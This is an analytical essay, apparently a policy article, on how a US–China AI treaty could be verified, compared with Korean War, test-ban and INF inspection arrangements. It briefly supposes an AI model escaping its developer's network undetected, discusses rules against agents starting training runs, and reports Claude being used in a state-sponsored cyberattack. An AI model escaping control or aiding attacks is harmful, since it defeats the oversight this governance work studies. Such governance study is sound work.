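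In 1986, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl two days after the reactor exploded and before Moscow had announced the accident. By contrast, an AI model that escapes its developer's control inside a company's own network may leave no trace abroad. If it attacks outside systems, the victims will have records of the attack but may not know that a model was responsible.

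A government would also have reasons to stay silent, because a useful report describes what went wrong and may reveal an unrepaired weakness or the abilities of an unreleased model. A company could classify the event as an ordinary software fault or as misuse by a customer. If it was unsure what happened, it could delay its report until the warning was too late to help.

A case from November 2025 shows how quickly the facts would become a political dispute. The American company Anthropic reported that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of an attack on about thirty organisations. Chinese officials denied involvement, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants either side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents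 involving its models. Under that arrangement, the United States would have had to decide whether to warn China about an attack attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

An inspector would need Anthropic's logs to establish what Claude had done, and Chinese records to establish who had directed it. Both governments would have grounds to refuse to hand them over, and a team with only one set of records would be in roughly the same position as the Swedish and Swiss officers at Uiju, who did not have the flight log.

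Inspectors would also learn little from the number of reports, as in Korea. A country with more models in use, or with companies more willing to publish their failures, would send more warnings even if it were just as careful.

### Which disputes measurement could settle

Each claim contains something an instrument or a clerk could establish, and something that people would have to judge:

| Claim | Measurement could show | People would have to judge |
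|---|---|---|
| Number of chips at a declared site | How many are there, and whether they match the list | How to compare chips of different designs |
| No training run above the limit | How long the declared chips ran, and on which jobs | Which calculations belong to one run |
| Model tested before release | Whether the tested and released files are identical | Whether the tests were adequate |
| Dangerous incident reported | When a warning arrived | Whether an event was serious enough, and who caused it |

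Counting chips depends least on judgement, and incident reporting depends on it most. That is unfortunate for the current talks, which have begun with testing and incidents, probably because neither subject yet requires either side to admit an inspector.

A member who rejects a chip count has to say which serial number is wrong, and anyone with access can recheck it. If a member calls a test inadequate, the objection may be sincere, and a second visit would not prove it mistaken. Even with measurements, a determined partisan could still disagree, as the dispute over the grenade throwers at Pusan showed.

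The negotiators could settle some of the judgements in advance by writing narrower rules. For example, they could require a warning whenever a model gains access to a computer outside its developer's network without permission, rather than after any "serious" incident. They could also publish a table of chip equivalents and revise it every year. Inspectors would then have less to argue about, but a company that knows the exact limit can design its product to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800.

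## The case for the United States and China inspecting each other

In Korea, the UN Command first wanted the two sides to inspect each other, but settled for neutral inspectors. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) made the general case for reciprocal inspection. Lawrence Finkelstein, vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, thought negotiators had given it too little attention.

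He first argued that a government mainly wants inspections to show whether its rival is complying, so that it can decide whether to stay in the agreement. Its own inspectors suit that purpose, because it knows how reliable they are and their reports reach it directly. The two sides also don't have to agree on an international body's staff, budget and voting rules, which had troubled every disarmament negotiation since the war, and they can settle small complaints privately.

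After the inspection at Uiju, the commission split over what its officers had seen and sent no report. An American officer on the same airfield would have reported to the UN Command that evening, and no Polish or Czechoslovak member could have held the report back. But the northern side would probably have refused to show the flight log to an American too.

A government that finds a violation may also want other countries' support before it responds. Finkelstein answered that it could share its evidence or bring observers from other states. But those states would still be hearing the case from the accuser, and American officials in the 1950s had found that this could do little to persuade other countries.

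Finkelstein thought reciprocal inspection would work if the parties were few, or organised into two sides, and if the inspection did not reach too deep into a country. His examples of reaching too deep were inspecting American electronics companies and questioning the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme. He expected the public and Congress to prefer international teams to Communist ones for such work. He also accepted impartial teams where the weapons were spread over too many countries, or where governments had already committed to impartial inspection, as some had in the talks on banning nuclear tests.

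### Three blocs and eight uncommitted states

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban in Geneva since 1958. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes the first Western plan, which called for 160 to 170 control posts around the world with 61 people at each, or about 10,000 staff, more than twice as many as the UN Secretariat employed. No technician could work at a post in their own country. The Soviet Union wanted local citizens to run the posts, with one "controller" from the other side.

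By April 1961 the Western draft had moved some way towards the Soviet position. Soviet citizens would hold a third of the jobs, Americans and Britons another third, and people from other countries the rest. But any team sent to investigate a suspicious tremor on Soviet territory would have an entirely American or British technical staff, and a team sent to the United States or Britain would have a Soviet one. Finkelstein pointed out that this was reciprocal inspection inside an international organisation. The West also offered a supervising commission with four members from each bloc and three from uncommitted states, which Moscow accepted on 7 April.

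The talks were already failing over who would run the organisation from day to day. On 21 March the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, had withdrawn his government's agreement to a single neutral administrator and proposed a council of three, with one member each for the Soviet bloc, the West and the neutral states. John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation* that the council could not act unless all three agreed, which he said would nullify independent inspection. The council would have reproduced the Korean deadlock even with a truly neutral third member, because a neutral cannot break a tie when every member has a veto.

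Moscow's reason was its anger at the UN Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, over the UN's operation in the Congo. According to Time's *The Three Horses*, Tsarapkin said his side would not let itself be "caught with a neutral" a second time. A Soviet memorandum of 4 June 1961 stated that "there do not and cannot exist neutral men". In *Statement by the Prime Minister*, Australia's prime minister, Menzies, quoted the memorandum and recalled that Tsarapkin had taken a very different view in January 1960, when he said there were three billion people on earth to choose from.

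The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. In November it dropped international control altogether and proposed that each side rely on its own instruments. Finkelstein objected that the plan gave neither side any access it did not already have and so might not offer enough assurance, but he did not object to its being reciprocal.

On 16 April 1962 eight states outside both alliances, including India and Sweden, proposed a compromise. National observation posts would collect the data, and a commission of scientists, "possibly from non-aligned countries", would interpret them. If an event looked suspicious, the country where it happened "could invite" the commission to visit.

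The two sides read that phrase in opposite ways. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twelfth Meeting* (1962), Tsarapkin said on 3 May that inspectors could come only if the host invited them. The American delegate, Arthur Dean, read the memorandum as making inspection obligatory. The wording supports Tsarapkin's reading, although Dean could argue that an inspection the suspect may refuse is of little use. Dean also listed what the eight uncommitted states had left out, including the commission's size, its voting rules, its funding and the nationality of its staff. He wanted scientists who also represented their governments, and no veto over sending a team. The memorandum had not removed the quarrels about staffing and voting that Finkelstein hoped to avoid.

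By 1963 the talks had narrowed to how many on-site inspections each side would allow per year. Jacobson and Stein report that the US Senate would not accept a quota of three. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and created no control body. Underground tests, the hardest to identify from abroad, stayed legal. Moscow had feared that inspectors of any kind would spy, so replacing neutrals with Americans would not have met its main objection. The three governments settled for banning the tests they could monitor without entering each other's territory.

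### American and Soviet inspectors at the factory gate

Washington and Moscow adopted reciprocal inspection 25 years after Finkelstein's article. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in December 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of these by 1991, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). Under the treaty, unlike the Korean armistice, each side first declared its inventory, which inspectors then checked against the missiles on the ground.

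Each side could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Counting every kind of visit, including those to watch missiles being destroyed, the Americans made 851 inspections in thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and its successor states made 540. These figures come from International Information Programs, a US State Department information service. The Americans had more to inspect, since 1,846 of the missiles were Soviet.

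Inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that each side could keep up to 30 people there. The Americans were at Votkinsk, in Russia, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still making a legal missile that resembled it. They checked what left the plant to make sure no SS-20s were among the legal missiles. Soviet inspectors did the same kind of checking at Magna, Utah, and neither group could move freely inside the factory it monitored.

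The visiting team wrote its report before leaving the site, the American and Soviet team chiefs both signed it, and each country kept a copy, according to an official history published online by the Federation of American Scientists. Nobody voted on the findings. Disputes that the teams could not settle went to the two governments, which could meet in a body called the Special Verification Commission. In March 1990, for example, Soviet officials sent missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them with a new X-ray machine. The Americans protested, and the two governments held direct talks and settled the rules for using the machine.

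The Special Verification Commission, like the Military Armistice Commission in Korea, had two sides and no neutral party to settle disputes. It did better mainly because both governments wanted the missiles gone. In 1989 both were destroying them ahead of schedule.

Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. From at least 2013 the United States complained that Russia was violating it, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. Washington said Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations of its own. Meetings of the Special Verification Commission did not resolve the dispute. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile, but American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge its range by looking at it. The United States withdrew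 from the treaty that August.

More inspections might not have saved the treaty, because inspectors had the right to visit only declared sites, and a new missile could have appeared elsewhere. With no outside inspectors, other governments had to choose between American intelligence and Russian denials, much as they had in Korea in the 1950s.

In two-party treaties, the parties nearly always inspect each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analysed 99 verification arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found this in 95% of the two-party ones. Using the same data, *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that international bodies were responsible for 9 of the 13 arrangements for challenge inspections. These figures count arrangements, so they show what governments would accept but give little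 evidence of how well the arrangements worked.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues still recommend a new international inspectorate for an AI treaty. They have in mind a treaty with many members, which would fail Finkelstein's first condition. They say they do not consider whether relations between the United States and China would allow one.

### Inspectors inside the AI companies

A treaty between only the United States and China would easily meet the first condition. In August 2026, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026), by two researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, proposed a form of reciprocal inspection for such a treaty, called Whole-Lab Inspection. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated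 AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

Under the proposal, American inspectors would work inside China's leading AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside America's. They could walk through offices and data centres, question employees, and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the companies' chips were doing. Choussat and Khoja compare this to what a company's head of information security can see, though the inspectors would have no power to run anything. Because no team could read everything, inspectors might use AI systems, either the company's or trusted outside ones, to search the records for possible violations.

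With this access, the inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips. The main one would restrict the use of AI systems to design their successors with little human involvement. To enforce it, inspectors would look at the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were research on making models more capable. Governments could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or stop agents from starting training runs. A rule could also cover post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills. Inspectors could check whether the training data was for, say, coding or medical diagnosis, and allow only approved subjects.

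Choussat and Khoja argue that the United States and China could verify an AI slowdown without new technology by letting inspectors see companies' secrets. Critics of a slowdown say that verification has to wait for tools that can prove compliance without revealing secrets. Choussat and Khoja agree that such tools cannot yet withstand a determined government, which could fake the work its chips appear to be doing. But the companies already save logs of their experiments, and most, according to Choussat and Khoja, also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could read these records at the companies' offices if they were given logins.

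The logs would still belong to the inspected side. At Manpo the trains always matched the list that the North Koreans had supplied, and a company could likewise keep its forbidden work off the systems it showed to inspectors. Whole-Lab Inspection has a better chance of catching this. One clerk could falsify a freight list, but falsifying a year of messages, code and chip records would take many employees, whom inspectors could question separately. A government might still manage it by threatening those employees.

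Inspectors could also do the work in another building. Choussat and Khoja would have auditors obtain production and sales records from the chipmakers, compare the totals with the chips in declared projects, and check satellite images and electricity use. They think this would let both governments count the chips with confidence. That seems too optimistic for chips already sold, because nobody has a reliable count of those smuggled into China.

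### Showing a rival the laboratory

Whole-Lab Inspection falls far short of Finkelstein's second condition. He gave two examples of inspection too intimate for rivals to carry out, and this proposal combines them, since foreign officials would inspect technology companies and question their staff. He also doubted that even an open society like the United States would easily accept inspection that might expose its industrial secrets. He counted it as an advantage that inspectors' reports reach their government directly, but here those reports would contain the other country's most valuable research.

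Choussat and Khoja present American and Soviet inspections as a precedent, and write that people who could count warheads in Siberia can check work logs in Shenzhen. But an inspector who reads an AI company's code and messages learns how its engineers build their models, whereas an American who counted missiles at the gate in Votkinsk did not learn how to build one. Access that proves compliance can therefore also weaken the side that grants it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, lists this "transparency-security tradeoff" among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

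Proponents of mutual inspection reply that the secrets are already leaking. Researchers change employers, publish their results and describe breakthroughs on company message boards. Rival governments can bribe or coerce employees, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before a company buys it. Proponents expect that if one country raced ahead, its rival would steal enough to catch up, so admitting inspectors would give away little more.

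Part of this is persuasive, since American critics of China also believe that theft is common. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a House committee in April that China's shortages of capital, talent and chips mean it must increasingly compete "through illegitimate means". But Congress held the hearing because it wanted the theft to stop, and a treaty that gave Chinese officials a login would be hard to defend before the same committee.

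The reply also treats leaks and inspections as nearly the same thing. A thief gets fragments, often late, and risks exposure, while an inspector would get a complete and current record by right. The harm from admitting inspectors therefore depends on how much sooner the rival would learn things, which Choussat and Khoja do not estimate. If the agreement collapsed, each side would keep what it had learned, and the side that had been behind would have gained more.

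The paper also suggests that if either country refused inspection, the other could use sabotage to slow it down, by cutting off chip supplies, poisoning its training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. A government that had heard this threat might not want the other side's officials studying its networks with the access of a head of security.

Military projects are even harder to inspect. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, one reader objected that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The reply was that large numbers of chips are hard to hide, and that refusing to reveal their use would itself justify sabotage, just as states may apply pressure over nuclear enrichment plants that inspectors cannot enter, and even destroy them.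 Iran's case counts against this approach, since the International Atomic Energy Agency knew less about Iran's uranium after the 2025 bombing than before it.

A smaller reciprocal arrangement could meet both of Finkelstein's conditions. American and Chinese inspectors could count chips at each other's declared data centres and monitor what enters and leaves, as American and Soviet inspectors did at Votkinsk and Magna, without reading anyone's code. This could help verify compliance with a limit on hardware. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that Washington first use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

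But Choussat and Khoja worry most about AI systems improving themselves, and an inspector at the door could not tell whether the chips inside were doing that or answering customers' questions. Somebody would have to read the laboratory's records. For that task, reciprocal inspection is least acceptable, and by Finkelstein's own reasoning a government would have the most reason to ask for inspectors who did not work for its rival.

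## The case for and against a panel of third states between the United States and China

Inspectors who work for neither rival would have to come from third states or from an organisation that third states help run. Several writers and governments proposed something similar in 2025 and 2026, but none of their plans would have a few outside states judge American and Chinese accusations.

### What outsiders could offer

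Third states would have their own stake in what the panel found. Sweden and Switzerland went to Korea to be useful, and a broken armistice would have hurt Koreans first. But an AI system that escaped its developer, or helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, could hurt people anywhere. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States and China account for about 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. That leaves about 10% for all other countries, which share the danger.

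Some third states could also act on what they learned. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. A convincing report of a violation might lead the Netherlands or South Korea to cut off supplies, which is the kind of damaging response that Iklé thought deterrence required. But both countries are American allies, so China is unlikely to accept them as judges.

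A panel could be most useful in handling secrets. The accused side has job logs and models that its rival would like to copy. The accuser relies on informants and intercepted messages, and may lose these sources if it reveals what they supplied. Officials from a third state could examine both sides' evidence and report which account it supports. The International Atomic Energy Agency did something similar in 1993, when it compared American satellite pictures of North Korea with its own samples.

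Those officials might not need to see much. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a data centre that both rivals have checked and that runs calculations without revealing the data. If it stood in a third country, China could submit its training records there and the United States would learn only whether they matched the declared run. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 post by Amodo, a hardware firm building a pilot system, proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else. The third state would then mainly guard the building and choose which records to test, which is a smaller job than judging compliance and one that rivals might more easily trust an outsider to do.

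Both countries' intelligence services would still want to break into the building, because it would hold evidence from both rivals. It would need the fifth and highest level of security on a scale from the American research institute RAND. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites this scale and found that no AI company had then reached the third level. A member state might also pass on what it learned, as the Czechoslovak and Polish officers did in Korea.

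### Plans that come close

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes neutral auditing of AI models against standards set by a neutral technical body. The standards would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including Chinese models that anyone can download. The United States would enforce the scheme by requiring websites that distribute foreign models to check for an American safety certificate, and China could build a similar system or rely on the American one. American users could therefore download only those Chinese models that had an American certificate, even though the standards would be neutral. MacCarthy leaves open who would appoint the technical body.

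On the same day, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the current talks should not aim at a treaty or even at shared norms. They want officials and technical experts to exchange methods, and they think any wider forum should stay "rigidly non-regulatory". Such a forum would have no rules to break, so it would not need anyone to judge compliance.

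Belfield went further in 2024 and proposed an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to check how well each state regulates its own AI companies. Only states that passed would be able to import the most advanced chips. The agency would grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes whose members included Britain, Japan, Singapore and the United States, but not China. Belfield thought an agency of American allies was more likely than one that included China.

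That forecast is plausible, but such an agency could not settle an American accusation against China. Beijing would see all its members as friends of the accuser, as if the Korean commission had consisted only of Sweden and Switzerland. The threat to withhold chips would also weaken as China made more of its own.

The United Nations already has a body that reports findings without issuing rulings, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members from all regions and presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations on the grounds that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, according to Tanner and colleagues. But the panel assesses research and does not inspect anything. Within days of the presentation, a critique in Tech Policy Press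 argued that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

Some writers look to "middle powers". Scholars do not agree on what the term means, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out, but in AI it usually refers to capable states other than the United States and China. ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture* describes these states as competing over supply chains and access to models while the United States and China set the pace. If they served on a panel, they would be judging their own suppliers.

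### The institutions in a draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than companies had already used to train many models, and require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

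Most countries could join the agreement, but an Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern it by consensus. The Council would appoint the director-general of a technical body and could recall that person, and either member could veto the body's decisions. Other states could take part in the debate if the Council invited them. Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement reflects where the power lies, and that an agreement with few decision-makers is easier to adapt.

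The two powers also do much of the inspecting. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site. The United States and China interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations whose work might hide forbidden research. Either can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must then give access within 24 hours to a team that both the accuser and the accused have approved. Officers from third states could serve on such a team, but the draft does not require this.

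A challenge inspection also needs the Council's consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. China and the United States could therefore each veto an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a deadlocked council cannot stop an inspection under that treaty. In this respect the draft is closer to the Korean armistice, under which deadlock could block an inspection.

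A division of the technical body receives whatever secret intelligence national agencies choose to share. Under the draft, the division must protect state secrets, but another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If an American agency sent in a tip about a Chinese site, Beijing would get it too, so American agencies would presumably withhold their best evidence. The same clause could endanger whistleblowers. The draft protects their names, but a report of what happened in one room on one night may identify its author.

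If an inspection is blocked, Scher and colleagues would let a state with credible evidence of a forbidden project act on its own. The state should normally try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but it may eventually sabotage or bomb the site without permission from the agreement's own Council. That Council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own attack. Both countries also have a veto in the Security Council.

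Between the vetoed inspection and the attack, the draft has no step in which an outsider says whether the accusation is true. A panel of third states would be most valuable at that point. Scher and colleagues are probably right that both governments will insist on relying on their own analysis, but an outside report could still matter to other governments deciding whether to join the sanctions or condemn the attack.

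### Who would count as neutral

The Korean armistice treated any state as neutral if its combat forces had stayed out of the war. The United States and China are not at war with each other, so the same test would admit all 191 other members of the United Nations, including Japan, an American ally, and North Korea, a Chinese ally.

Stricter tests would ask about a state's alliances, its dependence on either side's chips and cloud services, its technical skill, and whether both rivals would accept it. Four plausible candidates do unevenly on them:

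| | Military ties | Chips and cloud | Technical skill | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No alliance, but buys American fighters | Mostly American | Trained a large open model, Apertus, in 2025 | Western sympathies |
| Singapore | No alliance, but hosts American ships and aircraft | Mostly American | Runs an AI safety institute | American suspicion over chip smuggling |
| India | No alliance, but works with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad | Mostly American | Many engineers, few leading models | Chinese, over their border conflict |
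| United Arab Emirates | Hosts American forces | American, with large new sites planned | Trained the Falcon models | Chinese, over its dependence on Washington |

All four fail on chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries by how many advanced American chips they could buy, and it put all four in the middle group, below close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but the United States could bring back a similar one.

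*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, concludes that building a data centre at home does not guarantee a country control over it if a foreign company runs it. The Emirates have the most to lose. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that the agreements President Trump announced there and in Saudi Arabia in May 2025 could put important American strategic assets in the region. Ahmad Shadid, the founder of an AI infrastructure company, told TechRound that the Middle East's neutrality is real but "built on access to US chip infrastructure".

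Switzerland has the longest record as a neutral, but for decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known about this since 1993. A Chinese negotiator would surely raise this if Switzerland offered to guard China's training records. Switzerland is also open to economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and three months later it agreed to cut the tariff to 15% after Switzerland made concessions.

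Singapore depends more evenly on the two countries, because it needs American chips and trades heavily with China. In April 2025 it hosted a conference where researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere worked on a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. But earlier that year it had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A Singaporean judge could be asked to rule on a Chinese data centre whose chips had passed through Singapore. Depending equally on both countries might also make a judge reluctant to rule against either.

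India chaired the commissions that handled Korean War prisoners and supervised the truce in Vietnam. Beijing would be unlikely to trust it in that role now. Twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps.

The United States and China are also recruiting countries into rival groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group formed to secure supply chains for chips and AI, which had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Singapore, India and the Emirates had all signed. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. If each side named two panel members from its own group, the panel would repeat the Korean arrangement.

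The need for technical skill further narrows the choice of states. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known concentrations of AI chips in operation. Few officials in these countries can have seen a very large training run firsthand, so a panel would probably have to hire people who had worked for American or Chinese companies.

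### What Washington and Beijing say about outside judgement

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions within the United Nations on setting up an international body to govern AI. In the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, it called the UN the main channel for governing AI and wanted more developing countries involved. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, think China probably prefers the UN because it wants to keep the United States from controlling global safety standards. In both texts, China also demanded respect for each country's own policies and practices, which a government could cite against any finding it disliked.

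Chinese scholars have been more explicit about what China would refuse. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not be drawn into compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", and that AI governance could not become a closed club of a few technological powers (quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). These are not government statements, but the trade in chips suggests that officials agree. American rules let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China only after they had passed through the United States for testing. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that Beijing could see accepting such conditions as recognising Washington's authority over the rules.

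American officials have given Beijing grounds for suspicion. Treasury Secretary Bessent said during the May 2026 summit that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then roll them out to the world.

The US government objects to outside authority over AI more generally. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could paralyse AI development, though he welcomed international rules that encouraged the technology. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The United States was one of two countries that voted against the General Assembly's appointment of members to the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, while 117 voted in favour.

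Washington does overrule its own companies when it sees a danger. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before releasing it, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. But ten days later, the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, by mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. An administration that keeps this power for itself is unlikely to give it to a Swiss or Singaporean panel.

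Both governments have faced panels of outsiders before. A World Trade Organization panel usually has three members from countries outside the dispute. In 2014 the organisation ruled against China's limits on rare earth exports in a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan, and China lifted its quotas soon afterwards. In 2020 a panel ruled that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. The United States appealed, but the appeals body could not hear the case because Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges, so the ruling never took effect. China refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the 2016 ruling against it.

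China's compliance over rare earths shows that a great power will sometimes accept an outside ruling, but that dispute concerned trade, not security. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states gave up some sovereignty to let in nuclear inspectors because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. If that is right, a panel would have to wait until both governments feared AI enough to accept one, and neither is yet acting as if it does.

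Negotiators could partly meet both objections. Joint rules would address China's complaint about American-defined standards. Washington might object less to a small panel that answered only to the two governments than to a UN regulator, but Beijing wants wide membership.

A panel would also need a counterpart in each government. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, no American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions and diplomacy with China over AI risks, and China also lacks a clearly empowered evaluator. A ministry that answered the panel's questions might have no power to let its members into a facility.

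### One accusation, three designs

A hypothetical dispute shows how much the panel's design matters. Suppose the two countries have agreed to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 AI chips and to train no model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The United States accuses China of running an undeclared centre with 20,000 AI chips beside an aluminium smelter. Its evidence is satellite pictures, a shipping record and a tip from an employee it will not name. China replies that the building holds ordinary servers for a video company.

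Suppose the accusation is true and the chips have just begun training one model. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, they will reach the limit in 145 days. Suppose also that each state on the panel votes with the side that named it, and that China will admit any team the panel sends but will not show it the job logs.

**Two states named by each side.** The United States asks for an inspection, and the vote is two to two, so no team goes and China never has to turn one away. Washington publishes the pictures and the shipping record but keeps the tip secret to protect the employee who gave it. Most other governments believe whichever side they already trusted. The model passes the limit on day 145.

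Beijing might decide that a tied vote looked bad and tell its two states on the panel to vote for the inspection. The officers would then count the chips together, unless the operator had moved them while the members argued. But the officers could still disagree about whether the centre was "in operation" and so needed declaring. The panel would then forward two reports, as the Korean commission did over the Red Cross complaints in 1953, though both would give the same number of chips.

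Suppose the panel has the same four states and an agreed chair from Singapore. It votes three to two to send a team, which counts the chips by day 20. The panel then correctly finds, again by three to two, that China should have declared the site. The American side also wants a finding that China has broken the training limit. The chair rightly votes against it, because nobody has seen the logs and the chips have not run long enough to exceed the limit.

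The United States can now ask other governments to act on an official finding instead of on its own word. China publishes the two dissenting opinions and accuses the chair of giving in to Washington. When the chair's term ends, China may refuse to accept another Singaporean, much as North Korea forced out the Czechs and Poles when it stopped trusting them. A chair who wants to stay therefore has a reason to look for fault with the Americans next time, whether or not they have done anything wrong. The chair's position is hardest to defend in close cases, where the casting vote matters most.

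**A technical staff publishes findings without ruling on compliance.** The staff can inspect a site at either side's request unless both governments object. They arrive within days. On day 10 they publish the number and type of chips, and report that the site is missing from China's declaration and that the operator refused to show the logs. They do not say whether China broke the agreement.

China can no longer call the machines ordinary servers without accusing the staff of lying, so it argues instead that the chips are slow and that 20,000 should count as 9,000. If the agreement includes a table for converting one type of chip into another, anyone can check the arithmetic. If it doesn't, the staff have no power to settle the dispute. Russia attacked the chemical weapons inspectors over Douma, and China could attack these inspectors in the same way, by pointing to their nationalities and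 former employers.

The outcomes change if the accusation is false, or if China refuses to let anyone in:

| | Two states from each side | With an agreed chair | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building holds only ordinary servers | A team goes, 4–0, but the panel splits 2–2 on clearing China | The panel clears China, 3–2 | The staff publish what they found, which clears China |
| China refuses entry | No team, 2–2, so there is no official refusal | The panel reports the refusal, 3–2 | The staff report the refusal |

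An innocent government therefore has as much reason as an accuser to avoid the evenly split panel.

None of the three designs switches off the chips. The chair and the staff can only give other governments a better reason to respond before day 145, and the staff can do so ten days sooner. The chair also issues a ruling, which matters when the rules are unclear. If the rules are clear, most readers of the staff's report can work out the ruling themselves.

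The technical staff need a director, and the dispute over neutrality would probably shift to the choice of that person, as it did in the test-ban talks of 1961. An AI agreement could follow the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and let an outside authority choose the director if the parties could not agree, but the United States and China would have to agree on that authority before they had anything to accuse each other of.
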